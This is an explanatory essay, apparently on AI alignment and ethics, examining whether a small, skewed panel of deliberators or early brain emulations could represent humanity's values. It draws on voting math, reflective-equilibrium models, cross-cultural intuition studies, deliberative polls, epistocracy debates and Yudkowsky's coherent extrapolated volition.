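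| Strong disagreement | Panel accepts, humanity rejects | Panel accepts, humanity rejects | Both reject |
| Mild disagreement | Panel accepts, humanity rejects | Both reject | Both reject |
| Near agreement | Both accept | Both accept | Both reject |

Requiring a two-thirds majority prevents the mistake when disagreement is mild, but not when it is strong. It can also cause a mistake that a simple majority would avoid. If 72 percent of insiders and 58 percent of outsiders accepted a practice, about 60 percent of humanity and about 71 percent of the panel would accept it. Both groups would have a simple majority in favor, but only the panel would reach two-thirds.

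A demanding rule also favors the default, meaning whatever happens if no proposal passes. With strong disagreement, 64 percent of humanity would want to forbid the practice, which is less than a two-thirds majority. If all of humanity voted under that rule, neither permission nor a ban would pass, and whoever had chosen the default would in effect have decided the question.

Giving every member a veto avoids wrong acceptances by blocking almost everything, including a practice that 86 percent of humanity accepts. It also protects only people whose views are represented on the panel. Suppose one outsider in ten considers some action absolutely forbidden and no insider does. People with this view make up 8.8 percent of humanity, but a panel with ten randomly chosen outsiders has a 35 percent chance of including none of them. A panel of 100 chosen by a worldwide lottery would have about a one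 in 10,000 chance of doing so.

The organizers could instead require a majority within each group. Ten randomly chosen outsiders would then wrongly approve the practice only about 5 percent of the time if disagreement is strong, and about a quarter of the time if it is mild. This rule protects outsiders despite their few seats, but it lets 12 percent of humanity block anything the other 88 percent want. The organizers would also have to know in advance which groups need protection.

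These rules all count a person who barely prefers an option the same as one who desperately wants it. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) accounts for strength of preference by treating people and options as points in a space. The farther an option is from a person, the worse it is for them, and the best option has the smallest total distance from everyone.

In one example from Caragiannis and colleagues, the panel's members are about 3 units from both options but slightly closer to option A. Everyone else is 1 unit from option B and about 5 units from A. The panel picks A, although its members barely prefer it, and people's total distance from the chosen option is nearly five times what it would have been with B. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that any method of choosing a small panel without random selection can lead to a result about this bad, even if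 the organizers know how similar any two people in the population are.

A lottery that gives each person an equal chance does better, with an expected total never more than three times the best possible one. If there are only a few options, a fairly small panel chosen at random will on average come very close to the best result. The number of members needed grows slowly with the number of options and doesn't depend on the size of the population, so humanity's size alone doesn't make a panel of a few hundred too small. An unlucky draw could still produce a terrible panel. To limit that risk, Caragiannis and colleagues recommend a method that gives everyone the same chance while ensuring that large groups of similar people have members on the panel.

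### Known inputs and guesses

The calculations for the invented panel are exact, but most of the numbers a real organizer would need are uncertain.

- **Each group's share of humanity** is well known for nationality, age and sex. It is much less certain for traits such as willingness to risk one's life on an experimental scan.
- **Each group's share of the panel** is a guess until recruitment ends. Records of access to earlier technologies suggest who would be over-represented, but the figure of 90 percent is only an assumption.
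- **The gap between groups today** is known approximately for questions that surveys have asked, such as those on divorce and homosexuality. For most questions about the distant future, nobody has measured it.
- **The gap after long deliberation** is unknown, and it is the one that matters for the panel's final conclusion.
- **How typical the members are of their groups** is also unknown. As Meng explains, a sample can't reveal its own ρ, because it contains nobody who was left out.

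Pollsters can estimate ρ from past elections. Chooi used the 2016 value to correct the 2024 survey and reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 points to 5. The organizers of the first panel would have no earlier result to use, because nobody has measured what all of humanity thinks after a century of reflection.

They could still work backward from the size of error that would change the verdict. Suppose 40 percent of humanity would accept a proposal, so that an error of more than 10 points would reverse the majority. If insiders are 12 percent of humanity and hold 90 percent of the seats, a 13-point gap between insiders and outsiders would do that. If they hold half the seats, it takes a gap of more than 26 points, which is smaller than many differences surveys have found between countries. If they hold 20 percent of the seats, the gap would have to exceed 125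 points, which is impossible.

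## Whether deliberation removes the skew

A panel would deliberate before answering, so its members' first opinions matter only if they affect the final ones. In the invented panel, 80 percent of the insiders and 30 percent of the outsiders initially accepted a practice that most of humanity rejected. If deliberation left the outsiders' opinions unchanged, the panel would reject the practice only if support among insiders fell below about 52 percent, which would require more than a third of the insiders who began in favor to change their minds.

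### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers often describe moral reasoning as a search for reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman had the idea in the 1950s, and John Rawls later named it. A deliberator looks for principles that explain their judgments about particular cases, and revises the principles or the judgments when they conflict.

The starting judgments serve much like observations in science, so it matters which ones the deliberator admits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a permissive view that admits any opinion. Rawls was stricter and left out judgments that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. His filter would remove some carelessness and self-interest, but not much of the difference between cultures. A Swede and a Nigerian can disagree about homosexuality even if both are calm and certain and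 have nothing to gain.

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the method with the trolley problem. A deliberator begins with three judgments:

- A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
- A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
- A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.

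The deliberator then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle explains the first and third judgments but contradicts the second, so the deliberator must give up either the principle or the second judgment.

Freivogel uses a computer model that scores each possible combination of judgments and principles. The score gives 55 percent of the weight to how well the principles account for the judgments, 35 percent to how much a few principles can explain, and 10 percent to closeness to the original judgments. With these weights, the deliberator keeps the principle and decides that diverting the trolley is wrong. Most people in Awad and colleagues' trolley study would have diverted it. A deliberator can therefore reason carefully from common intuitions and reach a conclusion that most people reject.

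Someone who first approved of both the diversion and the push could more easily adopt the opposite principle, that one may kill one person to save five. They might then have to drop their objection to framing an innocent person. Both deliberators would have consistent views, so neither could point to a contradiction in the other's.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Some moral disagreements depend on mistakes about facts. Defenders of slavery often claimed that enslaved people could not run their own lives. A deliberator who believed this and then looked at the evidence would have to find another argument or give up the conclusion. People also notice their own society's assumptions more easily after reading how other societies have managed without them, and a panel would have time to read widely.

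In "wide" reflective equilibrium, deliberators must make their moral judgments and principles fit background theories as well as each other. These include theories of what a person is or how societies work. The philosopher Norman Daniels hoped this would make moral disagreements easier to resolve. For example, people who can't agree on whether an inheritance law is fair may still be able to find out how it affects poor families.

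Moral facts, if they exist, might also lead deliberators to agree. Astronomers with very different expectations come to agree about a comet's orbit because where the comet appears doesn't depend on what they expected. But most of a moral deliberator's data are their own judgments, so moral facts could produce agreement only if those judgments are sensitive to the facts. If everyone on the panel had grown up with the same moral blind spot, they could agree completely without discovering it.

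### Reasons to expect the starting point to matter

The philosopher Peter Singer objected in 1974, as have many others since, that reflective equilibrium preserves too much of what people believed at the start. Suppose two deliberators agree that a hungry stranger has a claim on their help and that a hungry parent has a stronger one. The first decides that everyone's needs count equally and treats the special claim of parents as a prejudice. The second decides that duties come from relationships and that strangers are owed only what is left over. Neither has overlooked a fact or made a logical mistake. Their choices probably depend on which original judgment felt more certain to each of them, and upbringing affects that.

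Other critics point out that even people who start with the same views can come to differ. When a principle and a judgment conflict, there may be several equally reasonable ways to resolve the conflict, and the choice affects which conflicts come up next. The order in which deliberators consider cases can also change the result. If they are right, an agenda could influence a panel's conclusions even if it left nothing out.

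Some supporters of long reflection now doubt that it would end in agreement. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider it unlikely that most people in an advanced future society would converge on the correct moral view and act on it. If there are no moral facts, they see little reason to expect different people's reflections to reach the same conclusions. Even if there are, people might learn them and not care. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining between people who have reached different conclusions. But bargaining makes the choice of panel members more important, because people left off the panel can't take part.

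### Simulated deliberators

To test these arguments, Freivogel generated 13,000 sets of sentences linked by random arguments and ran the model on each set from two randomly chosen starting points. The deliberators often failed to reach a single shared answer. Even one starting point can lead to several answers, because the model chooses at random between equally good revisions. But reflection did increase agreement. Freivogel concluded that reflective equilibrium allows more than one justified answer, but not just any answer.

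In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter modeled a whole community and got less encouraging results. Although they guaranteed that every member would reach an equilibrium and placed many constraints on how members deliberated, the community rarely converged on a small number of equilibria.

The two results are compatible, since people can agree more than they did before and still disagree about a lot. Both models are far simpler than a real panel. Freivogel's deliberators choose among seven sentences, never talk to each other, and accept the same background arguments in each comparison. People from different cultures might not share those arguments, so the model may make agreement look too easy. But real deliberators can hear objections they would never have thought of.

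Agreement among the members also isn't enough to correct a skew. Two members who settle a dispute may both end up further from what people outside the group would have concluded.

### The dispute over philosophical intuitions

Different starting points would be a smaller problem if people everywhere had much the same intuitions about philosophical questions. In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences* (2019), the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe argued that they do. Experimental philosophy uses surveys and experiments to test what people think about philosophers' examples. Early studies in the field had reported large differences between cultures and between men and women, which other philosophers took as a reason to distrust intuitions. Knobe thought later research had shown nearly the opposite. He cited 30 studies by 91 researchers, with 12,696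 participants, and called the similarities "downright shocking".

In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accused Knobe of cherry-picking. They listed studies that had found demographic differences, asked colleagues for more, and stopped at 100. The studies were the work of 205 researchers, and Knobe had cited only four of the papers that reported them. Ten of the studies were about the Knobe effect, which Knobe discovered.

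Stich and Machery reported a total of over 40 million participants, mostly because they counted decisions in the Moral Machine experiment rather than the people who made them. Counting people would bring the total to about 2.9 million. They acknowledged that the 40 million figure was misleading because three enormous studies dominate it, and reported over 93,000 participants across the other 97 studies.

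Neither list can show how much intuitions vary in general. Stich and Machery included only studies that had found a difference, so their list would contain 100 entries whether such studies were common or rare. They also counted differences in personality and thinking style as demographic, and did not report how large the differences were. Knobe's list has the opposite fault, and a small study that finds no difference may have missed one.

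In his reply, *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe accepted that the differences were real. He claimed that odd patterns first found among Western adults keep turning up in other places and in small children. For example, people as young as four are more likely to say that someone caused a side effect intentionally if it was harmful.

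He developed the argument in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (2021), where he pointed out that even disagreement can be stable across groups. In a study covering several world regions, participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. Forty-seven percent thought a person there could have free will and 53 percent thought not, with no significant difference between regions. On such a question, a panel from any one region would probably start with about the same mix of opinions as a panel drawn from all of them.

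Even a difference that the same paper calls small could change the result of a panel's vote. Several studies have asked whom a speaker is referring to when they use a name but are wrong about what its bearer did. Under one theory, the name refers to whoever fits the speaker's description. Under another, it refers to the person who originally received the name. Combining these studies, Knobe found that 56 percent of answers from Western participants fit the second theory, compared with 45 percent from Asian participants. He reasonably called this a small difference, since both groups are deeply divided. But a majority vote would favor the second theory if the panel's members were Western and the first if they were Asian.

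Knobe also suggested that some intuitions might vary more than others because parents talk to their children about morality and religion but never teach them what to think about puzzles over names or knowledge. Cultures could therefore shape moral intuitions much more directly. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists morality among the areas with substantial variation between societies. Knobe's evidence for stability is therefore weakest on the subject a panel would deliberate about.

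He did find one similarity that could affect how a panel argues. Researchers told American students about two people who disagreed over whether an act was wrong. The students were less likely to say one of the two must be mistaken when the pair came from different cultures than when both were American. Students in Singapore showed the same pattern. If deliberators share this tendency, a mixed panel might stop arguing sooner than a uniform one, because its members would more often decide that both sides could be right.

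### Tests of knowledge cases

The most thoroughly tested intuition concerns knowledge. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier described a man called Smith who has good reason to think that Jones will get a job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in his pocket. Then Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was justified and true, but most philosophers deny that he knew it, because he was right by luck.

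In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published a paper that started much of the debate, reporting that this intuition varied between cultures. Later researchers failed to replicate the result. Edouard Machery, Stich and others then tested two such cases in four cultures, and people in all four tended to deny that the character had knowledge. Some of the strongest evidence of stability therefore comes from philosophers who also criticized Knobe.

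In *Registered Replication Report*, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) described a later, much larger test, in which 4,724 people in 19 regions read three stories. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to credit a character with knowledge in an ordinary case than in a lucky one. The size of the effect varied by story and was smallest for the one from the original study.

How researchers ask a question can also affect the answers. Many philosophers think a person needs more evidence to know something when a mistake would have serious consequences. One project found virtually no sign of this in the answers of 3,530 people from 19 countries. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* explains that studies rarely find the effect when they specify how much evidence a character has, but consistently find it when they ask how much evidence the character would need.

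### Whether reflection moves people in the same direction

Psychologists use short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to measure people's tendency to reflect. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Knobe reports that people who do well on these puzzles are more likely to accept sacrificing one person to save five and to say that free will is impossible in a completely determined universe. The link with free will also appears among Asian participants. If reflection itself produces these answers, deliberation might push people from different cultures in the same direction. However, people who reflect more may also differ in education or personality, and nobody in these studies changed their mind as a result of reflecting.

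One study on Stich and Machery's list, however, suggests that deliberation may not remove the skew. Among 7,263 people, intuitive thinking was more strongly linked to social conservatism in WEIRD societies than elsewhere. A WEIRD panel might therefore become more socially liberal as it reflected, and wrongly assume that reflection affects everyone this way.

### The same deliberation in four countries

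Deliberation experiments are better evidence because researchers ask the same people before and after they deliberate. In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran one in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

For the deliberative poll, the polling company YouGov first surveyed about 4,000 people in each country. Those who joined the discussions received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over one weekend, they discussed the proposals by video in small groups, while a computer program managed the speaking order, encouraged quiet members and intervened if people were rude. Each group also wrote questions for panels of experts who disagreed with each other. Afterward, the participants answered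 the survey again.

In all, 1,545 people took part, and another 1,108 served as a control group that answered both surveys without deliberating. Participants in each country deliberated separately, in their own language, but followed the same agenda. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought AI had a positive impact.

| Country | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 | +4.1 |
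| Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 | +8.8 |
| Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 | +4.6 |
| United States | 49.8 | 54.4 | +4.6 |

All four countries moved in the same direction and stayed in the same order. The gap between Brazil and the United States was 27.8 points before the weekend and 27.3 after it, so an American panel asked to speak for Brazilians would have been about as wrong after deliberating as before. Spain moved closer to Brazil but further from Germany and the United States, which left the average distance between countries about the same.

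On some other questions, the countries' answers moved further apart. Agreement that chatbots save companies time rose by 9.8 points in Spain, to over 80 percent, but by only 0.3 points in Brazil, from around 50 percent. Agreement that chatbots will make people less lonely rose by 10.6 points in Spain and 0.1 in Brazil.

Chang and colleagues report that gaps between people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally narrowed, as both groups changed their views. Unlike the four nationalities, users and non-users took part in the same national deliberations and could hear each other's arguments. That may be why they converged, although many non-users also tried a chatbot for the first time during the study. If contact was the reason, a panel would narrow the gap between insiders and outsiders if it included both, but not if it included only insiders.

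The experiment is limited evidence even about the effects of a weekend of deliberation. Only about a third of the people surveyed were interested in participating, and about 39 percent of those invited took part. Sixty-eight percent of the Americans had at least some higher education, compared with 23 percent of the Brazilians, though the researchers reweighted the results by education, age and sex. The changes in the table are simple differences between the two surveys, without subtracting any change in the control group.

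Most people have held opinions about chatbots for only a few years, so those opinions are probably easier to change than opinions about abortion or God. Participants in another forum, in October 2024, also discussed a question about products, namely how AI agents should act on a user's behalf (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025). If people on opposite sides of the Atlantic stay 27 points apart on whether AI is useful, there is no obvious reason to expect them to agree faster on what makes a life worth living.

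### Groups of like-minded people

Discussion can also make a skew worse. Groups tend to move further in the direction their members already favored, which psychologists call *group polarization*. In a 1969 French experiment, students who already liked President de Gaulle liked him more after discussing him together, and students who were already critical of Americans became more critical.

David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie reported the same tendency in politics in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They had 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group contained people from only one city. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative, even when they gave their opinions anonymously.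 Group members also disagreed with each other less than before.

One common explanation is that if five of six people favor a proposal, most of the arguments they hear will support it, and some of those will be new to them. The other is that people like to be seen as good members of their group, so they may adopt a slightly stronger version of what the others seem to think. An emulation with a thousand years to deliberate might eventually hear every argument, which would weaken the first cause. The second would remain as long as the members cared about each other's approval.

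Polarization would increase the error of a skewed panel. A gap of 50 points between insiders and outsiders produces an error of 39 points. If discussion among the insiders widened the gap to 60 points, the error would rise to about 47.

Polarization isn't inevitable. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling and worked on the Meta forum, argues that groups in deliberative polls don't regularly polarize, because they have balanced materials, moderators and a mixture of opinions. The people in Colorado had little of this. A panel could copy these safeguards, but the mixture of opinions depends on who takes part. Balanced briefings can present an absent group's arguments, though probably not with the conviction of someone who believes them.

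### Years instead of days

These experiments all last between a few minutes and a few days, so none of them tests years of reflection. A weekend gives people time to learn some facts and hear the main objections to their views, but not to work through a moral theory, live by it for a decade and then reconsider. Countries that still disagree after two days might agree after two centuries, and groups whose views converge over a weekend might diverge again once they find out why they had disagreed.

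Professional philosophers are the closest available example of people who have reflected for years, though they weren't randomly assigned to do so. In a survey that Knobe cites, David Yaden and Derek Anderson found that philosophers' personality and demographic traits hardly predicted their views on a range of philosophical questions. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that long reflection might weaken the link between people's backgrounds and their conclusions. But philosophers still disagree about the main theories of ethics, and the survey can't show what people who never had the chance to become philosophers would have concluded.

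Philosophers' judgments also differ from other people's. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman gave a Gettier case to 950 professors in the United States and Canada and 224 people without advanced degrees, then ran a second study with 835 academics and 112 other people. In both, philosophers judged differently from laypeople and from professors in other subjects. The researchers suggest that philosophical training may create an "echo chamber of intuitions", in which people lose touch with how others use a concept. People with unusual intuitions may also be more likely to become philosophers. If training is the cause, a panel whose members spent centuries talking mainly to each other could become more unanimous and less like the rest of humanity.

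## When an unrepresentative panel would be a fault

A panel could end its deliberations with views that most of humanity rejects. Whether that would be a fault depends on the panel's job. People might want it to measure what humanity values, to find out what is right, or to make a decision that everyone can accept.

### Measuring values, finding out what is right, and deciding

Suppose 75 percent of the world's people think worship is good in itself, but only 15 of a panel's 100 members do. Suppose also that reflection would change nobody's mind. The panel concludes, by 85 votes to 15, that worship is valuable only for the comfort and company it provides.

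As a measurement of humanity's values, this is wrong by 60 percentage points. The panel has repeated the librarian's mistake, and good reasoning can't make up for it.

If the panel was trying to find out what is right, those 60 points don't prove it was at fault. If there is a fact about whether worship is good in itself, 85 people could be right about it even if billions disagree. The shortage of believers might still have done harm, because people who have never prayed in earnest may not understand what worship is like, and the panel might have rejected a poor description of it. But the 15 believers might have explained worship well enough to prevent this.

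Suppose the panel was deciding whether any of the resources of other star systems should go to places of worship. Believers could object even if the panel was right and knew exactly how many people disagreed, because strangers would have settled a question central to their lives without their consent. But people can consent to an unrepresentative body. They accept rulings from courts whose judges are nearly all lawyers, mostly because they accept the system that appoints judges.

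Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, draw a similar distinction between the values one might give an AI. *Psychological* targets are what people want, or would want if they were better informed. *Procedural* targets are whatever a procedure such as a referendum produces. *Normative* targets are what is actually good or right. One target can belong to several categories, and a panel can likewise have several jobs, all of which fall to one person in Christiano's design.

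How much a skew matters also depends on whether moral facts hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Someone who believes they do can tolerate a narrow panel of excellent reasoners, as long as the panel finds those facts. Others hold that moral truths depend on people's own attitudes. On that view, finding out what is right is much closer to measuring those attitudes, so it matters a great deal whose attitudes the panel starts from.

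### The exchange between Dai and Wyeth

In 2025, Wei Dai and Cole Wyeth argued about choosing the first emulations, in the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*. Dai asked whether a safety plan should rest on a disputed theory of what values are. Wyeth replied that his plan would work as long as some emulations could figure out what they ought to want. He added that if there was a danger of making a misconception permanent, organizers could choose the first few batches of people for their philosophical competence.

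Dai accepted that this would ease one of his worries, that people might do terrible things with the resources of entire stars or galaxies. But he expected many people to oppose the project because the candidates' values would not represent humanity's. For example, he wrote that philosophical competence "is highly correlated with or causes atheism", so the first emulations would include far too many atheists.

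If studying philosophy turns believers into atheists, many of today's believers might lose their faith after a century of reflection, and a mostly atheist panel could be a fair forecast of humanity's conclusions. If atheists are instead more likely to take up philosophy, the panel has an ordinary selection bias. Either way, today's believers would have reason to object. Dai did not argue that the atheists would be mistaken, so his objection is mainly about consent.

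He also asked why the first emulations, once they had power, would choose to scan everyone else. Wyeth answered that he could not guarantee himself a place but would fight for one. If he got it, he would probably try to upload many rationalists in the second batch, and he would not try to rule alone. (Rationalists here are members of an online community devoted to better reasoning, to which the site hosting the discussion belongs.)

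This was a remark in a comment thread, and Wyeth elsewhere suggested emulating more than ten people at first and eventually perhaps everyone. He also wants each emulation to serve the person it copies, so he was never aiming for a representative group. Still, the remark illustrates how a skew could persist after the first batch, as members choose colleagues they already know and trust. Dai called emulating carefully selected people "somewhat ok", but much scarier than the long pause in AI development he prefers, partly because power might corrupt them.

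Political philosophers have long debated a similar idea called *epistocracy*, in which people with special competence have more political power. Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections. The first is that people will reasonably disagree about who is more competent. For example, a devout Muslim may doubt the philosophical competence of anyone who dismisses God. The second, the *demographic objection*, is that even a group everyone agrees is competent may have biases, perhaps unintended, that undermine its decisions. Atheists could be excellent at logic and still share a bias about worship.

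The philosopher David Estlund also accuses defenders of epistocracy of the "expert/boss fallacy". *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about the debate, defines this as thinking that expertise is enough to justify power over others. A dietitian may know what a man should eat, for example, but has no right to lock his refrigerator. Jason Brennan, whose reply the post praises, argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. He wants to keep power from the incompetent, so he doesn't need to show that experts have earned it, though somebody would still have to decide who was incompetent.

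### Whether WEIRD values deserve extra weight

The best case for favoring people from WEIRD societies is based on their values, particularly individual rights and impartiality, and doesn't require them to be cleverer than anyone else.

Rights protect people whom a majority would otherwise harm. A survey average on wife-beating, for example, includes the opinions of husbands who benefit from it. Rights also guard against error. A society with religious freedom has room for both monks and atheists, unlike one that enforces a single faith. When nobody is certain which values are correct, a verdict that lets people live by different ones will probably do less damage if it is wrong.

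The case for impartiality can draw on evolution. Dale and Saad illustrate such arguments with someone who learns that they once took a pill designed to make them believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but they no longer have a good reason to hold it. Natural selection may have worked like the pill. It favored people who put themselves and their relatives first, so they would feel this was right whether or not it was. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution therefore undermines egoistic values but not benevolence toward everyone, which is harder to explain as an aid to survival. If WEIRD people are more inclined to treat relatives and strangers alike, their intuitions on this point might deserve more trust.

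But the argument from evolution could undermine rights. Dale and Saad also cite Joshua Greene, who considers *deontological* values, such as duties that hold whatever the consequences, less justified than values that concern only results. Individual rights are usually deontological. Other philosophers have used evolution to attack the desire for retribution and the preference for humans over animals, both of which are common in the West, and some have used it against moral values in general. Dale and Saad call all these arguments extremely controversial.

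These values are not exclusively WEIRD either. Schwartz and Bardi found that concern for all people ranked near the top of people's values in most countries, and the Chinese philosopher Mozi argued for impartial care more than 2,000 years ago. An organizer could look anywhere for people who believe in rights and impartiality. But if the organizer chose members because they believed in rights, their later agreement that rights are important would not be evidence that rights are important.

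The main objection is that WEIRD people would be judging their own case. They would probably assign the extra weight themselves, by the standards they grew up with. Kohlberg's test had this problem when it placed abstract individual rights at the top of moral development. Someone could also try to debunk WEIRD values by explaining where they came from. If Curtin and colleagues are right that attention to intentions is useful in societies of small families and changing acquaintances, Westerners might have come to value it even if it had no special moral importance.

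The favored values may still be right despite this objection. A judge who claims to own a disputed field may own it, but other people can't tell an honest ruling by her from a selfish one, so she should not hear the case.

If a panel is meant to measure humanity's values, giving one group extra weight is an error. If it is meant to find out what is right, extra weight could help, provided that group's values are better. If its decision will be binding, organizers could protect rights by limiting what any panel may decide, without giving WEIRD people more seats. No country voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, although eight abstained and much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote.

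### Yudkowsky's case for including everyone

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. The prediction would cover all of humanity, including people who had nothing to do with building the AI.

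One of his reasons was fairness, because he saw the programmers as "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Another was peace, since people would have a motive to fight over an AI that served only its makers. He also thought the programmers could be badly wrong without knowing it, as earlier generations had been about slavery.

Yudkowsky tested his answer by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and sincerely feared getting it wrong. They ask themselves how they would advise an atheist American Jew in the same position. He would refuse to implement the Qur'an, so they need advice that he might accept and would also want them to follow. Yudkowsky concluded that they would tell the man to include the whole world, because they could not persuade him to include only Muslims, and that he himself should follow the same advice.

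He rejected giving wiser people more weight, because programmers who chose the test of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. And if even the wisest people needed to improve before anyone could rely on their judgment, he saw no reason to limit that improvement to them.

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an online essay, proposes using a small group such as Nobel Prize winners rather than all of humanity. The essayist doubts that anyone could scan billions of brains, and expects laureates to have better values and fewer conflicts with one another. The essayist also considers the unfairness of leaving people out almost irrelevant compared with the joy and suffering at stake. If al-Qaeda were choosing, the essayist would prefer it to use all of humanity, but trusts their own judgment that laureates are better still. This position is consistent, but it gives nobody else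 a reason to accept the choice. One commenter replied that laureates stand out mostly for intelligence, which Yudkowsky's procedure already increases, and that great science is no sign of good character.

Yudkowsky raised a harder objection himself. Perhaps only 20 percent of people would care about kindness even after reflection, and the rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He called this "a real possibility", but in 2004 he opposed adjusting the procedure to rule it out.

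A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds a safeguard. The AI would first work out what everyone's improved wishes recommend. The improved wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, could then approve or reject the result but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would disregard everyone else's. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This would give the contributors, who might well be mostly WEIRD, a veto that the rest of humanity lacked.

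Including everyone doesn't make the voting rule safe either. Suppose representatives of all humanity must bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person takes control. Suppose also that one percent of people would create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Failure to agree is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to the other 99 percent, which is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the one percent could demand all the world's resources in exchange for doing no harm. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital text, Yudkowsky credited this point to Thomas Cederborg and agreed that nobody should use control by a random person as the starting point for negotiations.

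The Arbital text also acknowledges a weakness in its reasons for including all living humans but not animals. One reason is that if people would care about animals after reflection, the AI would discover this from the people's own wishes. But contributors could use the same reasoning to leave out the rest of humanity. The text therefore relies more on fairness and the need for political support. The need for support doesn't distinguish animals from an uncontacted tribe, since neither can withdraw support from a project. For including the tribe, the text argues that ignoring powerless living people would be unfair, that they will live in the resulting future, and that a simple boundary is easier to agree on.

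A commenter there doubted that giving every living human an equal vote is the obvious fair choice. Others might want to count future generations, everyone who has ever lived, or people in proportion to their present influence. Equal votes may also be a poor way to avoid conflict, because they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators best placed to obstruct the project. Yudkowsky's reasons can therefore conflict, since a fair panel might leave out or offend these people.

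### Moral diversity as a way to find errors

A panel could include many kinds of people without matching their proportions in humanity. Suppose its organizers invited five people from each of 20 moral traditions, some with a billion followers and others with a few thousand. The panel's average opinion would be a poor estimate of humanity's, but its members might notice more mistakes than a random sample would. There are only about 1,300 Hadza, so a worldwide lottery for 100 seats would select a Hadza person for about one panel in 60,000.

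People who learned the same assumption as children are unlikely to question it. *Moral Ought*, an essay by someone from a non-WEIRD society, describes a WEIRD acquaintance's argument that cleanliness could be a moral duty because it prevents disease. Many people in the essayist's society consider cleanliness, loyalty and politeness moral matters in themselves. One commenter could not imagine a value unrelated to welfare, and wondered whether this came from being WEIRD. If everyone on a panel assumed that all values concern welfare, they might study only whether worship makes people happier and not notice that it could matter for other reasons.

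Members don't have to be right to help. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* suggests replacing the claim that each person is the best judge of their own interests with a more modest "necessary interlocutor" principle that people should take part in deliberations about their interests. A believer may be wrong about why worship matters and still know something that the other members have missed. A few believers who can speak freely may be enough to contribute that knowledge, though their small number would still count against them in a vote.

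Some errors can survive in a very diverse group. A panel of free men from every ancient civilization would have included many defenders of slavery, so it would have needed enslaved people more than it needed another nationality. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that the moral reasoning of white abolitionists did little to correct the bias of slavery's defenders in the United States. Critics answer that animals have gained some legal protection without being able to argue or resist, so others can sometimes argue successfully on a group's behalf. On questions about the distant future, many of those affected do not exist yet, so no panel could include them.

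The case for moral diversity rests more on arguments like these than on experiments. Psychologists can test whether mixed groups solve puzzles better than uniform ones because the puzzles have known answers, but they can't run the same test on disputed moral questions, which have no agreed answers.

### Where the comparison with psychology holds and fails

The warning from psychology applies more directly to a panel that measures humanity's values than to one that tries to find out what is right. A claim that all humans reason in a certain way is false if people in one society don't. But a society that approves of wife-beating does not refute the claim that wife-beating is wrong. To show that a panel's moral conclusion is false, a critic needs an argument about the conclusion itself, although narrow membership is a good reason to look for one.

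Psychology has no close counterpart to the problem of consent. When researchers recruited American students instead of Namibian herders, they did not deprive the herders of a vote. For a panel with power over others, the debate about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, is a better guide than the debate about WEIRD sampling.

The largest difference is how easily people could correct a mistake. Some psychological claims stayed in textbooks for decades, but the people they misdescribed could mostly go on living as before, and researchers could later test the claims in places like Fiji. If a powerful AI carried out a panel's verdict, people might never get the chance to correct it, so a skew that is tolerable in a psychology journal could be unacceptable on a panel.

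If the verdict were only advice, it might be easier to correct than a psychological theory. Students in an experiment usually don't know how unusual they are, but deliberators could read surveys, question people outside the panel and reopen a decision. Yudkowsky wanted his procedure to be a starting point that could replace itself with something better. But the people in charge would have to want such corrections, which again raises Dai's question about why the first emulations would share their power.

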